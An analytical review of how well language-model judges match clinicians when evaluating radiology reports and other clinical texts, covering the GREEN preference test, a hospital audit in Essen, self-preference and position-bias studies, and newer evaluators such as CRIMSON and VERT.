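Ostmeier and colleagues conclude that the score predicts preferences better than the error counts do. The difference may be real, but the test is too small to show it, and all four intervals overlap heavily. Of the 53 pairs, the GREEN score got three more right than GREEN's error count. Even if the two methods disagreed on only those three pairs, equally good methods would produce a result this one-sided a quarter of the time, just as three coin tosses come up all heads or all tails a quarter of the time. With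 GPT-4's counts, the formula got four more pairs right than the plain count, and the corresponding chance is one in eight.

GREEN's error count did much worse here than on ReXVal, where it came close to human-human agreement, partly because ReXVal compares reports on different X-rays. A long report on a complicated scan has more chances for error than a short report on a normal one, so an evaluator can correlate with experts' error counts without finding the right errors. Huang and colleagues measured this effect by adding up the findings in the candidate and the reference, without checking whether any were correct. This total had a tau of 0.29 with experts' error counts on one dataset and 0.26 on another, where GREEN's score had a tau of only 0.18. In a preference test, both candidates describe the same X-ray, so the number of findings is much less useful for predicting the radiologists'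 choice.

### What could explain the gap

Under this test's rules, GPT-4 correctly predicted the radiologists' choices for 12 of 53 pairs when it gave its verdict directly and for 36 when it counted errors first. The difference is too large to be an accident of the sample. The model, the candidates and the reference reports were the same, so the change in format must have caused it.

It's less clear which part of the change helped. In the direct format, GPT-4 read both candidates in one prompt and could declare a tie. In the other, it read one candidate at a time, and a formula determined the preference. Four things changed at once: the number of reports in the prompt, the list of errors, the fixed weights and the option to declare a tie. Both formats had GPT-4 reason before answering, since the direct prompt also asked it to compare the reports first.

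The tie option is the strongest candidate, as the arithmetic above shows, and it also fits the instructions. GPT-4 had to focus on positive findings, so "equal" was a sensible answer when both reports correctly described the X-ray as normal. The radiologists still had to pick one, and may have chosen the report that read better or mentioned one more normal structure.

Counting errors may also help by settling close calls. Suppose the reference reads "Enlarged heart. Moderate right pleural effusion." One candidate reads "Enlarged heart. No pleural effusion" and the other "Normal heart size. Small right pleural effusion." Each gets one finding roughly right and misses something important, so a judge could reasonably call them equal. If GPT-4 counts the small effusion as a matched finding with a severity error, and all the errors as significant, GREEN's formula gives 1/2 to the first report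 and 1/3 to the second. The formula therefore favors the first report, though a radiologist might well prefer the second because it at least mentions the fluid.

Order effects may also have contributed, but the paper reports no test with the order swapped. In the chatbot study, GPT-4 showed considerable position bias, especially when both answers came from the same model, as the two reports did here. GREEN avoids this problem because it scores each report separately. Position bias alone can't easily push accuracy below 50%, though, because a judge that always favored the first report would be right about half the time unless the radiologists usually preferred the second.

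The missing X-ray is less likely to explain the gap, because GREEN didn't have it either. Its absence may help explain why no method got above 68%. If a candidate mentions a faint opacity that is visible on the X-ray but absent from the reference, the radiologists can give it credit, while any evaluator that relies on the reference will treat it as an error. Conversely, a reference may state that an effusion has grown since the last scan, which a radiologist who sees only the current X-ray can't confirm.

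The confidence ratings are a partial check on these explanations. If GPT-4 did badly only because the reports were so similar, its direct verdicts should have improved on the pairs where the radiologists were confident. Ostmeier and colleagues found this improvement for the GREEN score and say it distinguishes GREEN from both the error counts and the direct verdicts. This is some evidence that the similarity of the reports wasn't GPT-4's only problem. But the radiologists were confident about only some of the roughly 53 pairs, and their confidence may have come from something on the X-ray that the reference didn't mention.

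Later work also suggests that a judge may not need to count errors to do well. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) compared GREEN with other ways of prompting a judge and found that asking for a score directly gave the highest average correlation with radiologists. This result doesn't contradict the preference test, because the judge scored one report at a time instead of choosing between two. But it suggests that the problem with GPT-4's direct verdicts may have come more from comparing two reports, or from the "equal" option, than from the lack of an error count.

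Rerunning the direct prompt without the "equal" option would be a simple test. If GPT-4's accuracy rose to around 0.6, ties would explain most of the gap. If it stayed near 0.5, GPT-4 would have been unable to predict these preferences without counting.

### Where the prompt came from

The prompt for the direct verdict almost certainly came from *CheXagent* (Chen, Varma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper about a model that interprets chest X-rays. The GREEN paper doesn't credit a source for the prompt, but the wording is identical except for the tags that separate its sections, and six people worked on both papers.

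Chen and colleagues used the prompt to compare report generators. For 152 randomly selected cases from a private dataset, GPT-4 received the radiologist's report, CheXagent's version and a version by another medical model. Its verdicts favored CheXagent. The paper reports no comparison between these verdicts and radiologists' own. In a separate study, five radiologists compared CheXagent's text with physicians' text, but not with the other models' text.

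The prompt may have worked well enough for that purpose. The competing models were often much weaker than CheXagent, and the chatbot study found that GPT-4 agrees with people far more often when one model is much better than the other. Mistakes on single cases also tend to cancel out when GPT-4 ranks two models over 152 cases, provided the mistakes don't all favor the same model. In the GREEN test, the same model wrote both reports, and each verdict had to be right on its own. The 23% score on that task shows that the prompt's reliability shouldn't have been assumed, though it doesn't show that the CheXagent comparison was wrong.

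A later version of the paper, *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Chen, Varma and colleagues, 2024), evaluates the same task with three automatic metrics, which do not include GPT-4's verdicts.

### Newer judges and better-matched tests

No one seems to have published a rerun of the GREEN test on the same pairs with a current model, though judging 100 pairs in both orders would take only 200 verdicts. The 23% describes one prompt and a model from 2023, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the accuracy of pairwise judges in general.

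The closest recent counterpart is NeuroJudge, a pairwise judge for brain scan reports. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) used it to compare their own report generator with GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 on 3,933 scans. Like GPT-4 in the GREEN test, NeuroJudge compares two candidates with a radiologist's report, but its criteria are more specific. It judges how many of the clinically significant findings each candidate covers and how much each adds that the reference doesn't support. Zhao and colleagues describe NeuroJudge as validated by experts and report that their generator won 2.4 times as often as it lost against GPT-5.4, excluding any ties. The scans, reports and prompt all differ from those in the GREEN test, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of GPT-4's poor result came from the model's age.

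Other recent tests avoid some weaknesses of the GREEN design. *DiffVP* (2026), a paper on generating CT reports, has GPT-5 compare reports on five qualities, such as coverage of findings and anatomical detail, and allows no ties on any of them. It also randomizes the comparisons. A forced choice in the GREEN test would have given the judge the same options as the radiologists, and "equal" verdicts couldn't have lowered its accuracy. But GPT-5 must name a winner even when two reports are equally good, so a narrow win rate may come largely from arbitrary choices.

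*CRIMSON* (2026) gives its experts a different task in RadPref, a benchmark of 100 cases, each with a reference report and two candidates. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated every candidate from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (clinically equivalent to the reference). They judged correctness against the reference report, so the experts and the evaluators use the same standard. Separate ratings allow ties and show how much two candidates differ, so a pair rated 5 and 1 can be distinguished from a pair rated 3 and 2. A judge that answers "equal" for two reports rated 4 would be correct on RadPref, but "equal" could never be correct in GREEN's test.

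## The Essen hospital audit: pairwise, criterion-by-criterion and pass-or-fail judging

In the GREEN preference test, GPT-4's direct verdicts matched the radiologists on only 23% of pairs, far fewer than its error counts did. Pakull and colleagues compared judging formats on a larger scale in a November 2026 audit in *npj Digital Medicine*. They ran six language models as judges on four sets of German clinical texts that experts at University Hospital Essen had already rated. The judges agreed with the experts most when they scored one text at a time or checked it for errors, and least when they chose between two texts. But the audit used different texts for each format, so the format may not explain the difference.

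### Texts, judges and prompts

| Format | Texts | Experts | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | 3 or 4 clinicians, 7 criteria | 0.96 |
| Pointwise | 97 summaries of nursing records | At least 4 raters, 10 criteria | 0.80 |
| Pairwise | 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a person and one by a model | 4 clinicians, 5 criteria | 0.78 |
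| Pass-or-fail | 710 sections of letters that explain a tumor board's advice to cancer patients | 2 oncologists | 0.89 |

The agreement figures are versions of Gwet's AC. The 0.80 covers the eight nursing criteria that use a five-point scale. Most of the pointwise criteria, such as "accurate", "thorough" and "succinct", come from PDSQI-9, a rubric for clinical summaries. In the pairwise format, experts and judges could pick either summary or call the two equal. A section of a patient letter counted as faulty if either oncologist marked a major or critical error in it.

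All six judges were open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. Pakull and colleagues chose them because European data protection law restricts sending patient records to outside companies. The judges were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Mistral's Magistral Small, three Qwen models from Alibaba, and MedGemma, a Google model with extra medical training. They ranged from 24 to 235 billion parameters. One of the Qwen judges had also produced the machine-written half of the discharge summaries and all the summaries in the pointwise sets.

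The audit tested each judge with three prompts. The basic prompt contained the criteria as the experts had seen them. A second added detailed rules from the codebook the experts had used to prepare, and a third added examples of judgments. A fourth configuration took the majority vote of three judges with the basic prompt, but voting brought no clear benefit.

### Agreement in each format

| Task | Judges' agreement with the experts | Agreement between experts |
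|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, discharge summaries | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Pointwise, report summaries | 0.62 to 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Pointwise, nursing summaries | 0.69 to 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Pass-or-fail, patient letters | 0.52 to 0.88 | 0.89 |

The best judges agreed with the experts on patient letters and nursing summaries about as well as the experts agreed with each other. In the pairwise format, even the best judge fell far short of that. On which discharge summary was more complete, agreement between the judges and the experts ranged from −0.06 to 0.39, compared with 0.51 among the experts. These comparisons slightly favor the judges, because the audit measures each judge against the experts' consensus, which is less noisy than one expert's opinion.

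The pointwise figures also make agreement look better than it is, because they use AC2, which gives partial credit for near misses. On a five-point scale, a score that is off by one point gets 94% of full credit, while a pairwise verdict gets no credit for being close. If the experts gave every summary a 4 and a judge gave every summary a 5, they would never agree on a score, but the judge's AC2 would be (0.938 − 0.469) / (1 − 0.469) = 0.88, higher than any overall pointwise result in the table.

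No judge in the audit saw the same text in more than one format, which is the audit's main limitation. The pairwise set was small and was the only one with human-written texts, so the low agreement could come from the format, from these particular 35 pairs or from the way judges react to human writing. In the chatbot study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 judged the same answers in pairs and one at a time, and agreed with people equally often in each format. A similar test in Essen would have the experts and judges score all 70 discharge summaries one at a time, then check whether the higher score in each pair went to the summary that the experts preferred.

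### What swapping the order can show

Every judge saw each pair twice, once with the human-written summary first and once with it second. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), a study of non-medical texts, sorts the results of such a test into four patterns.

| Choice with the human text first | Choice with the human text second | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Human text | Content |
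| Model text | Model text | Content |
| Human text | Model text | Position: the first text won twice |
| Model text | Human text | Position: the second text won twice |

In Essen, the most stable judge, a Qwen model that reasons at length before it answers, changed its verdict after the swap in 17% of cases, while MedGemma did so in 34%. Some of these changes are probably random, since several judges also changed their verdicts when they were simply rerun.

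Most verdicts that changed when the order was swapped favored the first text. MedGemma matched the experts 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second. The experts nearly always preferred the human-written summary, so a bias toward the first text would produce this drop. Every judge did worse with the human-written summary second, though gpt-oss-120b fell only from 50% to 48%.

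Pakull and colleagues also use the flips as evidence that judges prefer model-written text, but the flips aren't good evidence of this. MedGemma's verdict moved toward the model's summary in 32% of cases and toward the human-written one in only 2%, and the other judges showed a weaker imbalance in the same direction. Apart from the rare ties, though, a flipped verdict is one vote for each text. If the count starts from the order with the human text first, as the accuracy figures suggest, a verdict moves "toward the model" when the judge picks the first text both times (the third row of the table). A judge with no preference for either author would show the same imbalance if it tended to pick the first text.

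The average over both orders is better evidence because it cancels out the effect of position. On average, MedGemma matched the experts 42% of the time and Magistral Small about 43%. Because the experts strongly favored the human-written summaries, an average below 50% means these two judges leaned somewhat toward the model-written ones. The average for gpt-oss-120b was 49%, about the rate expected by chance.

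### How the pairwise winners changed

Pakull and colleagues then asked what would happen if a hospital replaced its experts with a model judge. For the pairwise format they used gpt-oss-120b with examples in its prompt, one of the configurations closest to the experts. The winner changed in 41.7% of cases, with a 95% interval of 27% to 58%. The published percentages all fit 175 decisions (35 pairs on five criteria), so readers can work out the counts behind them.

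| | Human-written summary wins | Tie | Model-written summary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 148 | 14 | 13 |
| gpt-oss-120b with examples | 116 | 0 | 59 |

This judge picked the model-written summary in 34% of decisions, compared with 7% for the experts. It still picked the human-written summary about two-thirds of the time, so it favored model-written text only relative to the experts.

Of the 73 changed winners, 14 were ties that the judge turned into a win for one side, and the other 59 were reversals. Given the totals, the judge must have overturned at least 46 of the experts' 148 verdicts for the human-written summary and at least 7 of their 13 verdicts for the model's. It therefore chose the human-written summary in 65% to 69% of the decisions where the experts had preferred it, and in at least 54% of those where they had preferred the model's. The experts preferred the model's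 summary only 13 times, but nothing here suggests that the judge could distinguish the two kinds of case. Always choosing the human-written summary would have matched the experts in 148 decisions, compared with the judge's 102.

The experts agreed almost perfectly on one of the five criteria, "human-written". This criterion seems to be about who wrote the text rather than which text is better, so the 148 verdicts for the human-written text partly reflect the experts' ability to recognize human writing. Even if all 35 verdicts on this criterion went to the human-written text, the experts still favored it in 113 of the other 140 decisions, or 81%.

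Clinicians don't always favor human writing this strongly. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital scored 292 pairs without knowing who had written which summary. Both kinds had a median total of 14 out of 15, though the physicians' summaries were more complete and the model's were more concise. A judge that often picks model-written summaries might have matched the clinicians much better there than in Essen.

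### A shared taste or a preference for their own writing

Model judges outside medicine do seem to prefer model-written text. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models compare human-written and model-written summaries of news and how-to articles. They kept the summaries close to 100 words and counted a preference only if it stayed the same when the order was swapped. The judges rarely chose the human-written summary, whether they tended to favor the first position or the last. But the study had no human ratings of quality, so the model-written summaries may have been better.

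Żatuchin's data do include human choices. The data come from an earlier experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. All five picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people picked them 36% of the time. The models chose their own text only about two percentage points more often than the general patterns predicted, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Żatuchin concludes that the models share a preference for model-written text. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses running a company with a commercial interest in the question.

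Pakull and colleagues favor the same explanation. They rule out self-recognition as the main cause because other judges flipped toward the discharge summaries more often than the Qwen model that wrote them did. This argument is inconclusive because it depends on the flips, which mostly measure position bias.

Newer models do favor their own writing in medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. To control for answer quality, the study compared the rank each answer got from its own model with its average rank from the other seven. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did.

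All eight models showed this bias, from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt left the average almost unchanged, at 1.26. Revealing who had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, which suggests that the judges were responding to style or content rather than names. Ansari and colleagues haven't yet compared these rankings with physicians' rankings, so the study can't show whether a model or its seven rivals ranked an answer more accurately.

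These findings are compatible. A preference for model-written text that all the judges share can affect every verdict when one text is human-written and the other isn't. It has much less effect when models wrote all the candidates, which makes a model's preference for its own writing easier to see. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) also found this self-preference. Four of the five models tested gave their own answers higher grades than models from other developers gave those answers.

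A hospital therefore shouldn't use the same model both to write summaries and to judge them against a competing model's. Hiding the models' names won't help much.

### Ties and unanimous experts

The Essen judges almost never declared a tie, whereas GPT-4 in the GREEN test probably called more than half of the pairs equal. The tie rate therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and prompt, and a hospital can't assume that it reflects how similar the texts are.

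Model judges also rarely abstain. Philipp and colleagues let both physicians and models abstain when they lacked the knowledge to mark an answer. The physicians abstained more often on questions they found difficult. Seven of the nine models abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer, and two of the strongest never did.

Pakull and colleagues report that in pointwise scoring, the judges diverged most from the experts on items where the experts were unanimous. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares whole distributions of ratings, so the same error can produce a higher divergence when the experts agree. Suppose the judge gives a summary a 5, one point above the experts' median of 4. If all four experts gave it a 4, the two distributions don't overlap and the divergence is 1, its maximum. If the experts gave it 3, 4, 4 and 5, the judge's rating matches one of theirs and the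 divergence is about 0.55.

The judges' mean absolute error was slightly lower when the experts agreed, but the judges still made mistakes on items about which no expert had any doubt. An average over all items can hide these mistakes. In the pairwise format, the judges did worst when the experts were split, partly because the judges rarely called a tie.

### Overrated and underrated criteria

Disagreement on the pointwise scores was mostly one-sided. With examples in its prompt, gpt-oss-120b rated the report summaries an average of 1.31 points too high on "succinct", on a five-point scale, and overrated nearly all of them. The table shows the judge's average error on four other criteria, with a plus sign for overrating.

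| Criterion | Report summaries | Nursing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Comprehensible | +0.88 | +0.32 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |

The judge rated the summaries as short enough but not thorough enough, while the experts found them thorough enough but too long. Pakull and colleagues connect this to the known tendency of judges to favor longer text. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after accounting for which model wrote it. They also describe an experiment from *The Unreliable Judges*, a comparison of language models with 71 human experts, in which long answers still got high scores when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

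Overrating a summary's accuracy is more dangerous than overrating its succinctness, because a summary with a wrong diagnosis or dose could pass as reliable, while a wordy one mostly wastes the reader's time.

The judge scored "useful" too high on one set of texts and too low on the other, so a correction calculated from report summaries could make the scores for nursing summaries worse. If the judge had rated every summary 1.31 points too high, subtracting 1.31 would have fixed the scores, and a comparison of two models would have been right even without the correction.

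### What else would change without the experts

The same judge put 57.2% of the pointwise ratings in a different category from the experts. Many of these differences were only one point, which explains how AC2 could stay high. Some are also ordinary disagreement between raters. The audit's benchmark for a human rater is an average error of 0.53 points on report summaries and 0.82 on nursing summaries. Every judge did worse than the benchmark on report summaries, but most about matched it on nursing summaries.

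For the patient letters, Pakull and colleagues chose the Qwen judge that had found the most errors. It missed 10% of the sections with a major or critical error (95% interval 5% to 18%), while MedGemma, with the same detailed rules in its prompt, found only 13% of the faulty sections. But the Qwen judge raised so many false alarms that it had the lowest agreement with the oncologists of all, 0.52, so overall agreement is a poor way to choose a safety check.

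Pakull and colleagues conclude that the best of these judges could flag texts for clinicians to review but shouldn't replace the clinicians. That seems right for the letters, provided someone also reads a sample of the sections the judge passes, because clinicians who look only at flagged sections won't see the errors it misses.

### Detailed rules and examples

Adding the human raters' rules from the Essen codebook to the prompt increased the average pointwise error of every judge by 0.015 to 0.25 points, even though the rules define "succinct", a word that judges can misunderstand. The increase was greater for the larger models. Examples worked better, reducing the error of three judges by 0.055 to 0.08 points.

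Examples also raised pairwise accuracy for all six judges, by 14 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b. In patient letters, rules helped four judges find 7 to 10 percentage points more of the faulty sections but made MedGemma miss more. Examples raised the share found by 17 points for one Qwen model and lowered it by 15 for another. No prompt improved any judge's results in all three formats.

Pakull and colleagues think that a written rule forces a model to replace what it has learned about a word like "thorough" with an unfamiliar definition, while an example refines the meaning it already has. This is plausible, but the audit doesn't test it. The judges may also have followed the codebook more literally than the experts did, since clinicians who have read a strict definition can still fall back on their own sense of a good summary. This would also explain why larger models, which tend to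 follow instructions more closely, did worse.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order in which a rubric prompt lists the possible scores and the criteria can affect a judge's scores. The Essen audit tested for order effects only in the pairwise format, so it doesn't show that pointwise scoring is free of position bias.

### Commercial models

The audit's results might not apply to the strongest commercial models, but those models also have trouble with pairwise judging. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had three of them make the same head-to-head comparisons as clinical specialists. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which AI tool was best but not about the order of the rest. Kendall's tau averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favored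 its own answers.

Commercial models do much better on narrow questions. Philipp and colleagues had language models mark short answers to German medical exam questions as right or wrong, given the correct answer. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.71 for an individual physician. The task didn't require weighing completeness against brevity or comparing one text with another.

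### Experts and lay readers in dietetics and mental health

An earlier study suggests that LLM judges may differ from clinicians because they judge more like lay readers. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 each answered all 50. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their field and explained why. GPT-4 judged the same pairs in random order, and twenty lay readers, ten for each field, judged them later.

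| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay readers | 80% | 80% |

Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points in each field, or one question out of 25. The same instruction lowered its agreement with lay readers by one question, to 76%. Szymanski and colleagues think that expert personas generally help, but these differences are too small to support that conclusion.

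The difference between experts and lay readers is larger but is still only four questions in dietetics and five in mental health. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001, which isn't possible with 25 questions per field unless the test counted each person's vote as a separate observation. Still, the difference went the same way in both fields, and the experts' explanations make it more believable.

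The experts looked for harm that GPT-4 often missed. One psychologist objected to an answer that told the person what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. The dietitians flagged misleading claims about carbohydrates and ketogenic diets. GPT-4 tended to repeat details from the question and the answers, and it treated more detailed answers as clearer. The experts often wanted shorter answers that a patient could follow, and some psychologists worried that too much information would alarm an anxious reader.

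Szymanski and colleagues suggest that judges resemble lay readers because developers train language models mostly on lay people's preferences. They didn't test this, and GPT-4 may have lacked the clinical knowledge to notice what was wrong. A judge that lacks knowledge might improve with a reference answer, as in the exam questions, while a judge with lay preferences would need to learn from clinicians' ratings.

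## CRIMSON, VERT and RadMatch: later radiology evaluators compared with GREEN

In the Essen audit, adding the experts' written rules to the prompt made every judge's pointwise scores less accurate. Developers of radiology evaluators, however, have mostly made their rules more detailed. GREEN weights every significant error equally and gives credit for statements of normal findings, so a report can miss a pneumothorax and still score 0.88. Two evaluators from 2026, CRIMSON and RadMatch, use finer categories and longer instructions to address such problems. A third, VERT, keeps GREEN's prompt almost unchanged but also asks the judge for an overall score.

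CRIMSON, VERT and RadMatch each do better than GREEN in their developers' own tests, but the tests contradict each other. CRIMSON does better than GREEN in some papers and worse in another. Asking the judge one plain question produces about as much agreement with radiologists as RadMatch's whole procedure.

### CRIMSON: weighting findings by urgency

Like GREEN, CRIMSON compares a candidate chest X-ray report with the radiologist's report. Its judge, GPT-5.2, lists the abnormal findings in both and weights each one using guidelines developed with cardiothoracic radiologists.

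| Urgency | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1.0 | Tension pneumothorax (trapped air that presses on the heart and lungs) |
| Needs action, but not urgently | 0.5 | Lung nodule, moderate pleural effusion |
| Needs no action | 0.25 | Cervical rib (an extra rib at the base of the neck) |
| Expected or harmless | 0 | Wear in an older patient's spine |

The weight also depends on the patient's age and the reason for the scan, if the judge has them. Calcium in the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but can have one of 0.5 in a 25-year-old, in whom it is unusual. Normal findings don't count, because radiologists differ in how many they write down.

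The score is

CRIMSON = (credit for matched findings − weight of invented findings) / weight of all findings in the reference

Suppose the reference reports a tension pneumothorax and a cervical rib, which CRIMSON weights at 1 and 0.25. One candidate reports only the pneumothorax and the other only the rib. Each has one matched finding and one omission, so GREEN gives both 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. CRIMSON gives the first candidate 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 and the second 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. The second candidate's omission could kill the patient, so it should score lower, as it does under CRIMSON.

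GREEN produces a tie only if the judge counts the missing rib as a significant error. If the judge labeled it insignificant, the first candidate would get a perfect score of 1. GPT-4 rarely labeled errors insignificant in GREEN's test data, so a tie is more likely.

A candidate report that describes everything as normal scores 1 on CRIMSON if the reference is also normal, and 0 otherwise. The report that missed a pneumothorax but got seven normal statements right therefore drops from 0.88 to 0. If invented findings outweigh correct ones, a second formula keeps the score between 0 and −1. A candidate that invents one urgent finding and gets nothing right scores −0.5.

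CRIMSON is more lenient about wrong details. A finding of weight *w* with one important detail wrong, such as the side of the body, earns *w* × *w* / (*w* + 0.5). A tension pneumothorax on the wrong side keeps 67% of its credit, while a cervical rib on the wrong side keeps only 33%. *CRIMSON* argues that a partly correct finding still directs the radiologist's attention to the problem. That makes sense for a draft that a radiologist will check against the X-ray, but partial credit makes less sense as a measure of danger, because a doctor who acted on the report could put a needle into the healthy side of the chest.

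### RadJudge and RadPref

The same team built two tests. RadJudge has 30 cases in ten categories. Each case has several candidate reports, and three cardiothoracic radiologists agreed on their correct order. An evaluator passes a case if it ranks the candidates in that order, or gives them nearly the same score where the radiologists saw no clinical difference. CRIMSON passed all 30 cases and GREEN passed 10.

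This mostly shows that CRIMSON does what its designers intended, since the categories include patient context, normal findings, clinical significance and partial credit, the main features of its design. GREEN failed all three cases on patient context, but its prompt has no place for the patient's age. It passed all three cases on location, its weakest error type on ReXVal, so three cases per category are probably too few to judge any one skill.

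RadPref is the larger test, with 100 pairs of rated candidates. For each pair, it compares the difference between an evaluator's two scores with the difference between the radiologists' ratings. CRIMSON had a Kendall's tau of 0.64 and did better than all the older metrics, including GREEN.

The CRIMSON and GREEN scores were much closer on ReXVal, whose creators include a developer of each. *CRIMSON* split the 200 reports into four groups of 50 and compared each evaluator with the radiologists' counts of significant errors. CRIMSON's score agreed better with those counts in two groups, and GREEN's score agreed better in the other two. GREEN's plain error count agreed better than CRIMSON's score in all four.

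### VERT: letting the judge give the score

*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* introduces VERT, in which an LLM judge counts errors using GREEN's instructions, then gives the report an overall accuracy score between 0 and 1 that takes those counts into account. GREEN uses code to calculate its score from the counts, whereas VERT leaves the weight of each error to the judge and gives no instructions for setting it.

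The study compared VERT with GREEN, CRIMSON and other evaluators on two datasets. To keep the comparison fair, it ran each evaluator's prompts on the same general-purpose models, so "GREEN" here means GREEN's prompt and formula, not its small trained model.

*RadEval* includes a dataset, often called RadEvalExpert, of 208 reference reports with three generated candidates each. Radiologists counted the errors in every candidate, using GREEN's six categories plus one for unclear writing. In *RadEval*'s comparison of nine automatic metrics, the small GREEN model agreed best with the counts of significant errors, but its tau was only 0.18. The VERT study used the 148 references that contain a findings section.

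The other dataset, RaTE-Eval, has 444 test pairs covering nine types of imaging and 22 body parts. Its experts gave each candidate an overall score from 0 to 5.

| What the experts recorded | Judge model | CRIMSON | GREEN score | VERT | GREEN's error count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error counts (RadEvalExpert) | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
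| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Overall scores (RaTE-Eval) | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The figures are absolute values of Kendall's tau. In all six rows, VERT beat GREEN, often by a small margin, and GREEN beat CRIMSON. The study also tested seven more models on RaTE-Eval, and VERT came out ahead with all but two of the ten, GPT-5 mini and the open model Qwen3 30B.

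Differences in setup may partly explain CRIMSON's poor result. Its guidelines were written for chest X-rays, while RaTE-Eval consists mostly of other scans. Its developers also used GPT-5.2 as the judge, while the study used other models. But CRIMSON also lost on RadEvalExpert, which consists of chest X-ray reports.

The last column matters more than the small differences between the scores. GREEN's plain error count is by far the best evaluator when the experts counted errors, and the worst or nearly the worst when they gave an overall score. The prompt and the judge's answers are the same in both columns for GREEN, and the only difference is whether the formula divides by the matched findings.

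### Formulas, rubrics and reasoning effort

The VERT study also tested two more detailed prompts. Both told the judge step by step how to extract findings, match them and decide which errors are significant. One then gave it a formula to calculate the score with:

matched findings / (matched findings + 2 × significant errors + 0.5 × insignificant errors)

The other gave it a rubric with five bands. For example, a score from 0.50 to 0.74 meant several discrepancies or one significant error that affects the interpretation. The table shows the results on half of each dataset.

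| Prompt | GPT-4.1 mini, error counts | GPT-4.1 mini, overall scores | Gemini 2.5 Flash, error counts | Gemini 2.5 Flash, overall scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Formula | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Rubric | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| VERT | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The formula did worse than VERT in every column and worse than the rubric in three of four. Differences of about 0.05 could be chance, but the drops to 0.08 and 0.12 are too large for that.

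The formula itself is unlikely to be the cause. Apart from the effect of a small term for insignificant errors, doubling the weight of significant errors lowers the scores without changing their order, because both this formula and GREEN's depend only on the ratio of errors to matches. So the judge either counted differently under the longer instructions or got the arithmetic wrong, which GREEN avoids by leaving the arithmetic to code. The study can't distinguish these explanations, but a run in which code applied the formula to the judge's counts could.

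More reasoning before the answer didn't reliably help either. With GREEN's prompt on RaTE-Eval, Claude Opus 4.6's tau fell from 0.45 at low effort to 0.20 at high effort, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose slightly, from 0.35 to 0.37. Only Qwen3 30B clearly improved, from 0.04 without reasoning to 0.29 with it.

Examples helped more, as they had in Essen. Adding ten random RadEvalExpert reports, with scores based on the experts' assessments, to VERT's prompt raised GPT-4.1 mini's tau from 0.36 to 0.41 on that dataset and from 0.45 to 0.49 on RaTE-Eval. Training produced a larger gain, but not on both datasets. After training on RaTE-Eval's expert scores, Qwen3 30B reached 0.58 on that dataset's test reports, the best result in the study, but only 0.19 on RadEvalExpert, probably because it had learned how one group of experts gives scores.

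### Missed omissions

An evaluator can rank reports fairly well and still get the number of errors wrong. On RadEvalExpert, most of the judges overcounted errors in reports where the experts had found fewer than six, and undercounted them in reports where the experts had found more.

To see which errors the judges missed, the VERT study used GPT-4.1 to insert one, two or three significant errors into RaTE-Eval's reference reports. An expert who read 100 of the altered reports found six implausible. The judges found most of the invented findings but reported too few omissions when two or three findings were missing. With GREEN's prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's counts had a tau of 0.91 with the number of invented findings and 0.75 with the number of missing ones, and VERT did no better on omissions.

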